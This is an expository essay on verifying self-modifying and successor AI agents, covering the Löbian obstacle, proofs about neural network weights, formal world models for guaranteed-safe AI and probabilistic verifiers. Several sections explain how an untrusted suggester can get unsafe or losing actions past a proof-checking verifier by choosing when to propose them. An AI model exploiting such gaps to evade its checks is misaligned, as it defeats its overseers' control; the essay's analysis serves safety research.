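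It is tempting to reject the principle, because an agent with separate rules for "internal" and "external" changes can avoid the Löbian obstacle. Suppose the agent uses the formal system T and follows these rules:

- **External:** take an action in the world only with a proof in T that it leads to the goal or the null outcome.
- **Internal:** replace your own code only with a proof in T that the new code follows the same two rules and runs faster.

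To satisfy the internal rule, the agent has to compare two programs. It can prove that the new verifier accepts exactly the same texts as the old one, and this proof does not need the soundness premise that what those texts prove is true. The agent can therefore keep making such changes indefinitely without moving to a weaker logic. If T is sound, every later version will act as well as the first, and designers who believe T is sound can conclude this from outside the system.

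The agent can't recognize this, so it behaves inconsistently. Suppose it could either install a faster program on itself or build a second computer that runs the same program. It approves the installation under the internal rule. But building the second computer is an external action, so the agent has to prove that the program's actions will achieve the goal, and Löb's theorem prevents this. The agent therefore refuses to build the second computer, even though it would readily run the same program itself.

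The split also fails when the agent buys a new processor. The processor is part of the outside world while it is in a shop, but becomes part of the agent once the agent is running on it. If the agent applies the external rule to the purchase, it can't justify moving its reasoning to the new processor. If it applies the internal rule, it compares only the programs, and the same program can behave differently on different hardware. For example, a program that tests pairs of numbers by adding and multiplying them might be correct on a 64-bit processor, but the same code on an eight-bit processor could accept 130 and 134 and lose $1,000.

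Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other difficult case is a device that rewrites the agent, such as a robotic arm the agent builds to swap its memory card for one with new code. Moving the arm is an external action with an internal result. Under the external rule, the agent must refuse to move the arm, even if it would have accepted the same code as an ordinary update. If the agent instead applies the internal rule, it examines only the code on the card and ignores everything else the arm does, so its check would miss a voltage drop from the arm's motor that corrupts the registers.

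A designer could require the agent to prove separately that the change has no harmful side effects. That would catch the motor, but all internal changes have physical effects, since new code changes how long the processor runs and how hot it gets. A split rule may be sensible for a program that will always run on one well-understood computer and only replaces its sorting routines. It is much less suitable for an agent that expects to acquire new hardware or build other machines, and a successor more capable than its parent would have good reasons to do both.

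### Proofs about learned weights

The parent could prove its code premise by reading because the successor's program was short and designed to be readable. A neural network's source code is also short, but it multiplies and adds long lists of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure has adjusted. Two networks with identical code can have different weights, so one may write correct pairs while the other writes wrong ones. From the code alone, a parent could prove that the program finishes within a certain number of steps, but it could prove very little about which numbers the program will write.

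The weights are a finite list of exact numbers, so a logician can treat them as part of the program's text. If the network only makes suggestions and the rest of the program confines it, the parent doesn't need to prove anything about the weights. But if the network chooses actions by itself, the theorem has to be about the weights.

A common method is to calculate limits on what each part of the network can output. For example, a tiny network might have an input x between 0 and 1 and two hidden units, which compute max(0, 2x − 1) and max(0, 1 − 2x). Its output is their sum, and we want to prove that it never exceeds 1. Each unit's value lies between 0 and 1, so the method shows only that the sum can't exceed 2. This limit is too loose because the calculation allows both units to reach 1 together, which never happens.

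We can fix this by splitting the problem at x = ½. Below that point the first unit is 0, and above it the second is 0, so the output is at most 1 in both cases. This completes the proof, but it took two cases for a network with two units. Each unit can be zero or active, so n units can require up to 2ⁿ cases. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of experimental networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each network had 300 units, which gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, and their method worked because it ruled out most of them without examining each one.

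For many tasks there is also no specification. Nobody has a formal definition of a picture of a cat, so researchers usually prove something more limited, for example that no small change to a particular picture will alter the network's answer. In *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2024), Alessandro De Palma and colleagues trained seven-layer networks to make such proofs easier. They allowed every colour value in a small photograph to change by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. For about 35% of a standard set of test photographs, they could prove that the network's answer was correct and would stay correct under any such change. The network classified about 53% of the unaltered photographs correctly, well below what ordinary training achieves.

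Another approach is to prove that a network is accurate on average. One way is to run it on every possible input and count the correct answers, which amounts to a very long proof. For a network that reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest, this takes 64⁴ runs, or about 17 million. With twenty numbers, it would take about 10³⁶.

Jason Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They studied 151 small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, trained to find the largest number in a list. If you know that such a network gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the one with the most weight, you can check how it treats each of the 4,096 ordered pairs of numbers instead of checking every list.

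The researchers tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs seemed to require a better understanding of how the network works. When they couldn't explain some part of a network, they had to assume the worst about it. These worst-case allowances accumulate over the calculation, so the guaranteed accuracy may be far below the real one. The researchers identified this accumulation as a central obstacle to extending the method.

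Wilson Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, applied the method to networks with one hidden layer that had learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 such rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible input pairs. The proofs ran about three times faster than trying every input, and they guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks.

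In the register task, running a network breaks even if it writes a correct pair a little over 98% of the time. A builder who knew only that it would do so at least 95% of the time could expect, in the worst case, to lose $31 by running it. The language models in everyday use have billions of weights, and nobody has written a specification for most of what they do that a proof could show they meet.

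## Can formal logic describe the environment in which the successor acts?

In the register task, an agent acts when it has a proof that its action implies its goal. This works because the world of the task is closed, fully known and deterministic. Nothing from outside reaches the registers, the agent knows that both start at 0, and each state of the machine determines the next. The hardware axioms therefore imply that if the program writes 2 and 6, the registers will hold 2 and 6, and the agent can use arithmetic to prove that these values meet its goal.

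A house is different. Suppose a builder wants a household robot to keep the bedroom floor dry until seven in the morning. At eleven at night the floor is dry, the window is open and it may rain. The obvious action is to shut the window, so the robot needs a proof of this sentence:

*If the robot shuts the window at 11 p.m., the floor will be dry at 7 a.m.*

Any attempt to prove it runs into difficulties that AI researchers met when they first tried to describe everyday life in logic.

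### The frame problem

It is easy to write an axiom for what an action does, such as that the window is shut after the robot shuts it. But the robot also needs to know what its actions don't change. Nothing yet rules out that shutting the window wets the floor, or that switching off a lamp a minute later opens the window again. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes pointed out that a description of a changing world also needs axioms for what doesn't change, called frame axioms. The frame problem is that so many of these axioms are needed. Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque (2018), in *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, give the example of an object's colour, which stays the same when somebody opens a door, goes for a walk or elects a new prime minister of Canada. If the robot has 100 kinds of action and keeps track of 200 properties of the house, there are 20,000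 pairs of an action and a property, and nearly every pair needs an axiom that the action doesn't change the property.

Bacchus and colleagues use a solution by Raymond Reiter. For each property, the designer lists everything that can make it true and everything that can make it false, and assumes that the list is complete. One axiom per property is then enough. For the window it would be:

*After any action, the window is open if and only if the action opened it, or it was already open and the action did not shut it.*

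The robot now needs 200 of these axioms instead of almost 20,000, and can prove that the window stays shut while the robot switches off lamps and washes the dishes. But the assumption of completeness can be false. If the designer forgot that a gust of wind can push the window open, the robot can still prove that the window stays shut, and may be wrong. Without the assumption, it would merely be unable to prove this. Reiter's solution uses the situation calculus, a logic in which every change results from a named action, so the designer has to include wind, visitors and burst pipes as actions.

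Such a list can be nearly complete for a processor. The manual describes every instruction, and engineers designed the registers to keep their values until an instruction changes them.

### The qualification problem

The robot also has to prove that it can shut the window. In the situation calculus, each action has a precondition axiom, which gives the necessary and sufficient conditions for the action to be possible. In an example from Bacchus and colleagues, a robot can pick up an object if and only if it is holding nothing, it is next to the object, and the object isn't heavy.

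For the window, a designer might require that the robot is beside it and has a free hand, and that nothing on the sill is in the way. But the wood may have swollen in the damp, the handle may be loose, or a neighbour may have tied a washing line to the hinge. The qualification problem is that somebody can think of another obstacle however long the list is.

If the designer lists only a few things that can stop the window from moving, the robot will wrongly prove that the window will move on a night when the wood has swollen. Adding the condition "and nothing else prevents it" would make the axiom true but unusable, because the robot could never prove that nothing else was in the way. People assume that the window will move and change their minds if it sticks. Classical logic doesn't permit this because it is monotonic, which means that adding premises never invalidates a conclusion already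 proved.

### Logical and causal consequence

Suppose the house has a lawn sprinkler and the robot has ten years of records. On every night that the sprinkler ran, the bedroom floor stayed dry, because the previous owner watered the lawn only when the forecast was good. If a designer adds this regularity to the axioms, the robot has a very short proof:

1. On any night when the sprinkler runs, the floor stays dry.
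2. So if the robot runs the sprinkler tonight, the floor will stay dry.

The robot turns on the sprinkler, leaves the window open, and the rain comes in. The inference is valid. A conclusion follows logically from premises if it is true whenever they are, whatever makes them true, whereas a causal consequence is something the action brings about. The first line was true for ten years because of the owner's habits, and became false once the robot ran the sprinkler for a different reason.

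This difference causes no problems in the register task. The hardware axioms describe how the processor executes an instruction no matter who issued it or why, so they remain true when an agent acts on them. If "the action implies the goal" is true and the agent takes the action, the goal is achieved.

The difference also matters when an agent compares actions. In classical logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. Suppose the robot is only going to shut the window. Then "if the robot floods the bathroom above, the bedroom floor will stay dry" is true, because the robot won't flood the bathroom. But to rank its options, the robot has to know what would happen if it did.

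The situation calculus is better suited to this because its axioms describe the effects of every action, including those nobody takes. But the designer has to know which regularities are causal before writing the axioms, and cannot deduce that from ten years of records.

### A successor that can look

So far the builder knew that the window was open. Usually a parent has to build its successor before this is known, and the successor has to check the window each night. In their 2013 draft, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore add sensors to their agents. The successor reasons from its axioms and from sentences its sensors supply, such as "the bedroom window is open at 11 p.m.". The parent hasn't seen those sentences, so it needs a theory of what would make them true of the house.

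The parent builds this theory in set theory. In outline, it represents the house as a mathematical structure, which consists of a set of objects (windows, floors, times) and, for each property, the set of things that have it. "The bedroom window is open at 11 p.m." is true if the pair of that window and that time belongs to the set for "open". "A and B" is true if A and B are both true, and a "for all" sentence is true if it holds for every object in the set. Set theory can define truth in this way for any structure that is itself a set. Arithmetic isn't strong enough for this, because by a theorem of Alfred Tarski's it can't define truth for its own sentences.

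With this definition, the parent can prove a trust lemma, by which whatever the successor proves from its observations is true. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. The successor's general axioms are true in the structure.
2. Every sentence that its sensors add is true in the structure.
3. Each rule of inference leads from true sentences only to true sentences.
4. So every line of every proof the successor writes is true in the structure.
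5. So if the successor proves that an action achieves the goal, the action achieves the goal.

The parent doesn't have to know what the sensors will read, just as it didn't have to know which numbers the successor would write. It can prove line 3 in set theory. But it has to assume that the structure matches the house, and it has to assume lines 1 and 2, which connect the successor's beliefs to the house. The lemma doesn't remove the Löbian obstacle either. Set theory can't define truth for all its own sentences, so the parent can't use this argument to trust a successor that reasons in the same set theory.

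Line 2 requires sensors that never err. Suppose a magnetic switch on the window reads "shut" when the window is ajar. The successor takes the reading as a premise, proves that the floor will stay dry if it does nothing, and leaves the window ajar.

A second sensor can make things worse. If a camera adds the premise "the window is open" while the switch adds "the window is not open", the successor's premises contradict each other, and every statement follows from them. The successor can then prove, for example, that smashing the crockery will keep the floor dry, and its verifier will accept the proof because each step is valid.

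The designer could have the sensors add only sentences such as "the switch read 'shut' at 11 p.m.", which are true even when the switch is faulty. This removes the contradiction, but the successor then needs an axiom to infer the window's state from the switch's reading. The axiom "if the switch reads 'shut', the window is shut" is the same assumption that failed before.

### Noisy sensors in logic

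Bacchus and colleagues, who presented an early version of their work in 1995, keep the logic but treat a sensor reading as evidence rather than as a premise. In their example, a robot's sensor gives the distance to a wall as 3.1 metres. The robot becomes more confident that this is the distance, and it can take further readings if it needs to be surer. Its movements are also imprecise, so it may try to move 0.7 metres and actually move 0.8.

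They describe a movement with two numbers, as advance(*x*, *y*). The robot chooses *x*, the distance it tries to move, but doesn't control *y*, the distance it actually moves. When it tries to move 0.7 metres, one of the actions advance(0.7, *y*) takes place, and the robot doesn't know which. Each of these actions has a single outcome, so Reiter's solution to the frame problem still works. The robot can also prove whatever is true for every possible *y*. For example, if *y* is always within 0.1 metres of *x* and the robot starts exactly 3 metres from the window, it can prove that trying to move 0.7 metres towards the window will leave it between 2.2 and 2.4 metres away.

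If the errors have no fixed limit, the robot has to fall back on degrees of belief. Suppose the switch on the window is right 95% of the time, and the robot starts out with no idea whether the window is shut. One reading of "shut" makes it 95% confident, and a second, independent one makes it 99.7% confident. If the camera disagrees, the robot becomes less confident, but the disagreement doesn't let it prove that it should smash the crockery.

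A designer can still prove theorems in this logic about what the robot should believe, given certain error rates. "The robot should be 99.7% confident that the window is shut" can be a theorem even when the window is wide open. Somebody has to test the switch to get the 95% figure. If the switch is stuck, the second reading adds nothing to the first, so a designer who assumed that the readings were independent will get the wrong confidence level even though the proof is valid.

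### The case for proofs about physical outcomes

Some researchers nonetheless want proofs about what AI systems will do in the physical world. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, argue that such proofs are the only sure way to control an AI more intelligent than people, since no AI can prove a falsehood or do something provably impossible. Their plan resembles a suggester and verifier on the scale of a society. An untrusted AI would propose a design or an action together with a proof that it is safe, and secure hardware would check the proof before the proposal was carried out. Checking a proof can be simple, and one program that does so for ordinary mathematics has only 300 lines.

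They illustrate the plan with a scenario in which terrorists use AI to make and spread a deadly virus. The plot could fail at every stage because the molecule-design software, the DNA synthesizers, the chips running the AI and the drones carrying the virus would each work only when given a proof of safety.

Tegmark and Omohundro base their main argument on Gödel's completeness theorem, which is different from his incompleteness theorems. The theorem is that if a statement is true in every model of some axioms, it can be proved from those axioms. They infer that, since computers have only finitely many states, any safety property that has no proof can be violated, and a powerful AI may find a way to do so.

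This is right for a computer that follows an exactly known rule. If the computer can never reach a bad state, a list of all the states it can reach is itself a proof. But if the robot can't prove that the floor will stay dry, this shows only that its axioms are compatible with a wet floor. The axioms might, for example, leave open whether the roof has a hole, even though it has none.

For safety, the opposite case is more important. A proof that the floor can't get wet covers every situation the axioms allow, but not the gust of wind the designer forgot, so "provably impossible" means impossible in the model. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge part of this problem. Their list of unsolved challenges includes bounding the error when a computation stands in for a physical system. They also warn that somebody could hack a camera and alter its pictures. They propose comparing several sensors, but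 say a formal framework for measuring the reliability of the result is still needed.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a "guaranteed safe" AI system in terms of a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system affects the world, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification *with respect to the world model*, or gives an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. Without a world model, a proof could cover only the commands the robot sends, not what happens to the floor.

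They rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it succeeded:

| Level | World model | Example for the household robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training | The robot has practised in other houses |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A neural network predicts whether the floor will get wet |
| 2 | Learned models of cause and effect, tested against models that people made | Engineers test whether the learned models give enough weight to a standard account of how rain gets in |
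| 3 | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | Builders have checked every cause of damp in the model |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they correctly simplify the laws of physics | The behaviour of the window in wind follows from physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification covers all possible worlds | The robot never sends the command "open the window" |

The example for level 5 is a fact about the robot's program alone, which is why it holds in every world.

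Dalrymple and colleagues let the world model contain a set of things a person might do, so nobody has to predict exactly what people will do. The verifier then has to check the specification for each action in the set. Bacchus and colleagues treat the unknown distance *y* in much the same way. If the set includes a guest opening the window at 3 a.m., the proof must show that the robot will notice and shut the window in time. Adding actions to the set makes the proof harder to find, but makes the set less likely to leave out what the guest actually does.

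They also apply the arithmetic of repeated errors to the world model. If the model's chance of being wrong is at most ε at each of *n* steps, a specification proved for those steps will hold in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the robot's model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong in any minute. Over the 480 minutes from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m., the floor will stay dry with a probability of at least 95%. Over thirty nights, the guarantee falls to about 24%. The proof can be perfect in both cases, but ε has to come from evidence.

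For this reason, Dalrymple and colleagues want the running system to check for signs that its model is wrong, and to hand control to a trustworthy backup if it finds any. The backup has to suit the task, because switching off the controller of a moving car, for example, would be dangerous.

### Dickson's objections

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that proofs apply to symbols, and that no engineered system in the physical world has a guarantee of the kind these researchers want. One of his examples is the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to make sure bugs would not cause the onboard software to fail, but they had no proof that the spacecraft would land. According to figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20% of the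 risk. If so, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

Dickson also thinks that the most serious threats are too complex to model. He argues that to predict precisely whether a new virus would harm people, you would have to simulate the virus and a human body over several years. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, specially simplified cell with 2 billion atoms.

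Even a perfect simulation would need the body's initial state as input. The initial state in the register task is two zeros, but researchers at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of one human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would require 1.4 million petabytes.

The proof must also match the machine. Someone who buys a DNA synthesizer with a valid proof of safety still has to know that their particular machine is wired as the proof describes. A person using a chatbot over the internet can't check which system is at the other end. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that proofs will help parties who don't trust one another to cooperate, as inspections have done for nuclear treaties. Dickson replies that such proofs would need intensive and continuous physical inspections.

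### How far the replies go

Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered the general objection that the world is too complex to model. A world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. They also argue that an AI can be very dangerous only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that sufficiently accurate models must therefore be possible. This second argument is less convincing, because an AI with a harmful plan needs to predict only whether that plan will work, whereas the verifier needs a model that covers everything relevant to safety. The AI's own model might also consist of weights that nobody can interpret.

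Their last answer is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. A builder who tests the robot on a hundred nights, for example, assumes that later nights will be similar. Writing an assumption down lets other people examine it but doesn't make it more likely to be true.

On measurement, Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that perfect knowledge of physics wouldn't be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic, for instance, also depends on the state of human cells. They propose to infer such facts from data, with cautious allowances for uncertainty. Dickson complains that they don't explain how. For such facts, the robot's builder would be relying on evidence about the body rather than a proof.

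One commenter said Dickson attacked a stronger claim than his opponents had made, because Dalrymple and colleagues mention machines that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. Such a machine doesn't need a simulation of the human body. It compares each order with a list of forbidden sequences, and a proof that it never makes anything on the list is much like a proof about pairs of numbers. Biologists would still have to decide whether the list is complete. But his opponents also made the stronger claim. In their terrorism example, Tegmark and Omohundro want design software to produce only what is "provably safe for humans", and Dalrymple and colleagues include among their examples a system that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses is below a set limit.

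In the LessWrong discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro replied to Dickson that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify, as Steinhardt also argued in the dispute over Rice's theorem. Omohundro added that physicists already have a complete formal account of everything in ordinary human experience, and that engineers have formal models of their own fields.

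A commenter who favoured designing code for verification still thought the larger plan was unrealistic. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. It is much harder to prove that the program will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server through a series of harmless-looking requests. The proof would have to describe every system the program might affect. This example involves only software, where every state is exact, and the commenter expected the same problem to be far harder in biology.

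Two others argued about whether physics could fill the gap. One said there is no general method for deriving the behavior of everyday materials from the basic laws, and that someone who knew quantum field theory but had never seen water freeze could not work out how it freezes under pressure. The other answered that physicists know what they leave out when they simplify and why they can do so, but probably agreed with the first about the prospects for formal verification.

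*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who fears that a proof of safety based on current physics might become irrelevant the next time physicists revise their theories. This is a smaller worry than the others, because Dalrymple and colleagues would require the system to stay within conditions where present theories are known to be accurate. A new theory of black holes would be unlikely to change predictions about rain coming through a window. Missing information about the loose handle is much more likely to make the robot fail.

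Later in the discussion, Omohundro described the more limited aim of protecting infrastructure from attack, for example with hardware that provably doesn't leak its cryptographic keys. Another participant objected that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure in a hidden place. Omohundro agreed that this might be a huge problem.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing Python programs, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only shifts the difficulty to showing that the model matches reality. He would prefer researchers to spend their time working out directly what could go wrong.

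Someone has to think of the gust of wind, with or without a proof. But once the builder has good evidence for a list of, say, 20 things that may or may not happen during the night, a verifier can cover all of the roughly one million combinations.

### Learned world models

Most existing demonstrations are about code. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a neural network that learned to add numbers. An automatic tool turned what the network had learned into a Python program, and his team proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. The proof is about a short program and needs no model of the physical world. Tegmark takes it as a sign that the wider plan is feasible. He wants the law to forbid artificial general intelligence without at least quantitative safety bounds.

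Research in 2026 still addresses how to obtain a trustworthy world model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model from experience while building a symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. The agent would then correct its behaviour when it departed from the specification. The proposal draws on earlier methods for measuring how much accuracy an agent loses by simplifying its model, and for guaranteeing that a change to its behaviour is a safe improvement. It remains a research programme, and verification of the symbolic version still depends on the accuracy of the learned model.

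Yu (2026) warns in the survey *Towards Safe World Models* that an accurate world model isn't necessarily safe. Errors can also enter through the agent's observations, memory, planning or actions, and later updates can preserve them. Accuracy can be misleading even for the household robot. Suppose rain would blow in through an open window on five nights a year. A model that always predicts a dry floor is then right on 360 nights out of 365, almost 99%, but a robot that relies on it will never shut the window.

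## What goes wrong when the successor acts on probabilities?

A household robot can't prove that the bedroom floor will stay dry, but it may be able to show that it probably will. In their 2013 draft, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff tried keeping the parent's argument from the register task and changing only the criterion of action. The successor would need a proof that its action has a high enough expected utility, instead of a proof that the action succeeds. They found that this change removes the protection against a bad suggester, because probabilities aren't monotonic.

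### One more fact

Suppose a warehouse sent out 1,000 parcels last month and 990 arrived on time. If all you know about a parcel is that it was one of the 1,000, you should be 99% confident that it arrived on time. Then you learn that it went through a certain depot, which handled 12 of the parcels and delivered 8 of them late. Your confidence should fall to 4 in 12, or about 33%. Later you learn that it left the depot by motorcycle. Three parcels did, and all three arrived on time, so now you can be certain that this one did too. Your confidence was correct at each stage, given what you knew at the time.

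If all 1,000 parcels had arrived on time, neither fact could have changed your mind, because the 12 and the 3 were among the 1,000. Anything true of every member of a group is also true of every member of a smaller group within it, but a percentage can be very different in the smaller group. A proof stays valid when premises are added for the same reason. The theorem is true in every situation that the original premises allow, and a new premise can only rule out some of those situations.

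Only an improbable fact can overturn a confident belief. If a belief has a 1% chance of being false and you learn something that had a probability of *p*, the chance that the belief is false can rise to at most 1%/*p*. A fact that was as likely as not can therefore raise it only to 2%. The news about the depot had a probability of 1.2%, so it could have raised the chance of lateness to as much as 83%, and it actually raised it to 67%. This limit gives you little protection if somebody else chooses when you rely on the belief.

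### The coin

In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's example, an agent can take an action that pays $50 if a fair coin has landed heads and $10 if it has landed tails. The agent acts when the expected utility exceeds $20. The draft gives the expected payoff as $25, but it should be ½ × $50 + ½ × $10 = $30. Both exceed $20, so the error doesn't affect the argument.

Suppose the suggester has access to the result of the coin flip but the verifier doesn't, and the suggester proposes the action only on tails. Each time, the verifier receives a valid proof that the expected payoff is $30, so the check passes and the agent acts, but it collects only $10.

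To put a price on this, suppose the action costs $20 to take. The table shows what the agent can expect from 100 tosses.

| When the suggester proposes the action | Number of times the agent acts | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 100 | $1,000 |
| Only on heads | 50 | $1,500 |
| Only on tails | 50 | −$500 |
| Never | 0 | $0 |

The verifier gets the same valid proof in the first three rows, so it can't distinguish a suggester that adds $500 to the agent's profit from one that turns the profit into a loss.

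In the register task, the proof that 2 and 6 add to 8 holds on every occasion, so it doesn't matter when the suggester offers it. But "the expected payoff is $30" is an average over heads and tails, and this suggester offers it only in the tails cases, where that average doesn't apply.

The suggester doesn't have to be hostile. It might be a neural network that training has accidentally made more active after tails. The problem arises whenever the suggester's proposals depend on information the verifier lacks, and builders want clever suggesters because such suggesters can detect things that a small verifier misses.

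A stricter threshold gives only limited protection. Suppose the verifier accepts any action with at most a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, and the suggester can choose from a million actions that each carry exactly that risk, independently of the others. There is a 63% chance that at least one of them would cause a disaster. If the suggester can identify that action, it can propose it and the verifier will approve it.

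### Treating the proposal as evidence

The verifier could try to allow for this by asking what payoff to expect *given that the suggester has proposed the action*. Let *h* be the probability that the suggester proposes it after heads, and *t* the probability that it does so after tails. The expected payoff given a proposal is then

(50*h* + 10*t*) / (*h* + *t*),

which exceeds $20 only if *h* is more than a third of *t*. If the suggester proposes the action only on tails, *h* is 0, the expected payoff is $10, and the verifier refuses.

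But now the verifier needs *h* and *t*, so the parent can no longer ignore how the suggester works. Its proof of safety depends on estimates of what a system cleverer than the verifier will do. A good record doesn't guarantee that those estimates are right, because a suggester might treat heads and tails alike over a thousand small bets and then propose a large one only on tails.

A proposal can also carry more information than a yes or no. If the suggester tends to send longer proofs after tails, the proof's length is evidence about the coin, and so is its arrival time. The verifier would have to allow for all of this. The suggester's proposals may also depend on what it expects the verifier to accept, so the verifier can't measure *h* and *t* first and then choose a rule, because the rule may change them.

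The agent may face a similar circularity when it reasons about its own decision. If it can already prove that it will refuse an action, then it assigns taking that action a probability of 0, and the formula for a probability conditional on that action divides by zero. Demski and colleagues point out that conditioning on one's own action makes sense for an agent that doesn't already know the details of its own policy.

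A fixed threshold causes another problem when a good proposal is evidence that something bad has happened. Suppose a suggester with access to a smoke detector proposes calling the fire brigade only when the house is on fire. A fire costs $10,000 if the agent calls and $200,000 if it doesn't. A verifier that rejects any action with an expected loss of more than $5,000 will refuse to call. The verifier should compare calling with not calling, given the same evidence of a fire.

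### The draft's repair

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's own repair divides the world into two parts. One is a deterministic machine, which includes the successor's processor and the memory that stores its sensor readings, and ordinary logic describes it. The other is the uncertain remainder, such as the coin, and probabilities describe that. Axioms then join the two by giving observed facts a probability of 1. For the coin, they would be:

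- If the camera reads "heads", the probability of heads is 1.
- If the camera reads "tails", the probability of tails is 1.

The successor must make all its observations before it chooses an action. Until the camera reading arrives, it has no probability for heads and can prove only that the expected payoff is between $10 and $50. If the camera reads "heads", the successor can prove that the expected payoff is $50, and it may act. If the camera reads "tails", the expected payoff is $10, and the suggester has no valid proof to offer. The suggester can still withhold the proof after heads, but then the agent only misses an opportunity, as in the register task.

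Without knowing what the camera will show, the parent can prove that for any reading, the successor will act only if the expected payoff given that reading exceeds $20. This restores the parent's trust, because a probability may start without a value but never changes once it has one.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the repair a hack, and it has serious defects. The successor can't start with a prior probability, its degree of belief before seeing any evidence. If an axiom gave heads a probability of ½ and the camera then showed "heads", the successor could prove that ½ = 1, and therefore anything. So it can't bet on a coin it hasn't seen, even though the bet is worth $30 and costs $20. Almost every practical decision involves something the agent can't observe first.

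The repair also fails on ordinary evidence, where the thing the agent wants to know about is the cause of what it observes. Suppose a robot wants to know whether it rained in the night, and it can see the garden path. Its axioms give a wet path a probability of 90% if it rained and 5% if it didn't. If the probability of rain is *r*, the probability of a wet path is

0.9*r* + 0.05(1 − *r*),

which lies between 5% and 90% for every possible *r*. The robot looks out and sees that the path is wet. The joining axiom now gives a wet path a probability of 1, no value of *r* fits, and the robot's axioms contradict one another.

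Standard probability theory can handle this case. If rain falls on one night in ten, the path will be wet after rain on 9% of nights and wet without rain on 4.5%, so a wet path makes it 67% likely that it rained. The repair causes no such conflict if the robot observes a cause and predicts its effect, such as rain from clouds. But a sensor reading is normally an effect of the thing it measures. Even the coin example works only because its axioms treat the camera as infallible. With a camera that is right 95% of the time, the probability of the reading "heads" could never exceed 95%, and seeing that reading would produce the same contradiction.

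The two statements about the path conflict because they leave out the evidence they depend on. The probability that the path was wet was at most 90% before the robot looked and 100% afterward. Both statements are true if each mentions what the robot had seen.

### Utility given an observation

A year later, Fallenstein and Soares put the observation into the theorem itself. In their model, the suggester receives an observation *o*, and to get an action *a* past the verifier it has to prove this:

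*Given o, the expected utility of a is at least as high as that of the fallback action.*

The agent takes the fallback, a default such as doing nothing, whenever the suggester fails to provide a valid proof. For the coin, suppose the fallback is to decline the bet and keep the $20. If the observation includes the coin, a suggester that proposes the bet after tails must prove that $10 is at least $20, which it can't. If the observation doesn't include the coin, the suggester makes the same proposal after heads as after tails, because it is a deterministic program whose only input is *o*. The estimate of $30 is then correct. Unlike the draft's repair, this rule lets the agent bet on a coin it hasn't seen.

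The parent argues that, for each observation the successor might make, the successor's action is at least as good as the fallback. It then multiplies the value of each option by the probability of that observation and adds up the results. If the successor can see a coin flip and the fallback is worth $20 either way, the parent can prove that the successor will earn at least $20 on average. A good suggester would average $35 by taking $50 after heads and keeping $20 after tails. The parent doesn't have to work out that average, but it still has to assume that the successor's formal system is sound, so the Löbian obstacle remains.

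This protection works only if the suggester has no source of information except *o*. A suggester with its own microphone might hear the coin land. Training can be a less obvious source. If the suggester's weights contain traces of thousands of earlier tosses, and the coin-tossing machine follows a pattern, the suggester may be able to predict the result. The builder would then have to calculate the expected utility from evidence that includes what the suggester learned in training.

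*Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) gives a version of the proof in which arrows between variables show what affects what. The suggester has to compare the expected utilities of *doing* each action, given the observation, where doing an action means setting it from outside without treating it as a clue to its usual causes. This rules out the mistake of the robot that ran the lawn sprinkler because dry nights had always followed sprinkling.

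Soares also allows for the possibility that the parent fails to install the successor correctly, perhaps because of a cosmic ray or another agent's interference. The parent then has to show that the new fallback is good enough to make up for the risk. This condition can be strict. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a failed installation leaves a wrong pair in the registers, for an average loss of $1. Both the old and the new fallback leave the registers alone and earn nothing, so the parent would be comparing −$1 with $0 and could not use Soares's argument to justify building the successor. Yet if the successor always found 2 and 6 when correctly installed, building it would be worth about $19. The parent can't count that gain because it hasn't proved that the successor will ever act.

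Comparing actions with a fallback also avoids a weakness that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had noticed in fixed thresholds. An agent that only needs to average at least $20 has no reason to do better. In an example from the draft, with the sums scaled down, such an agent finds a way to earn $100. It chooses a 30% chance of taking the money, a 60% chance of doing nothing, and a 10% chance of burning $100 of its own. Its average gain is $30 − $10 = $20, which satisfies the rule.

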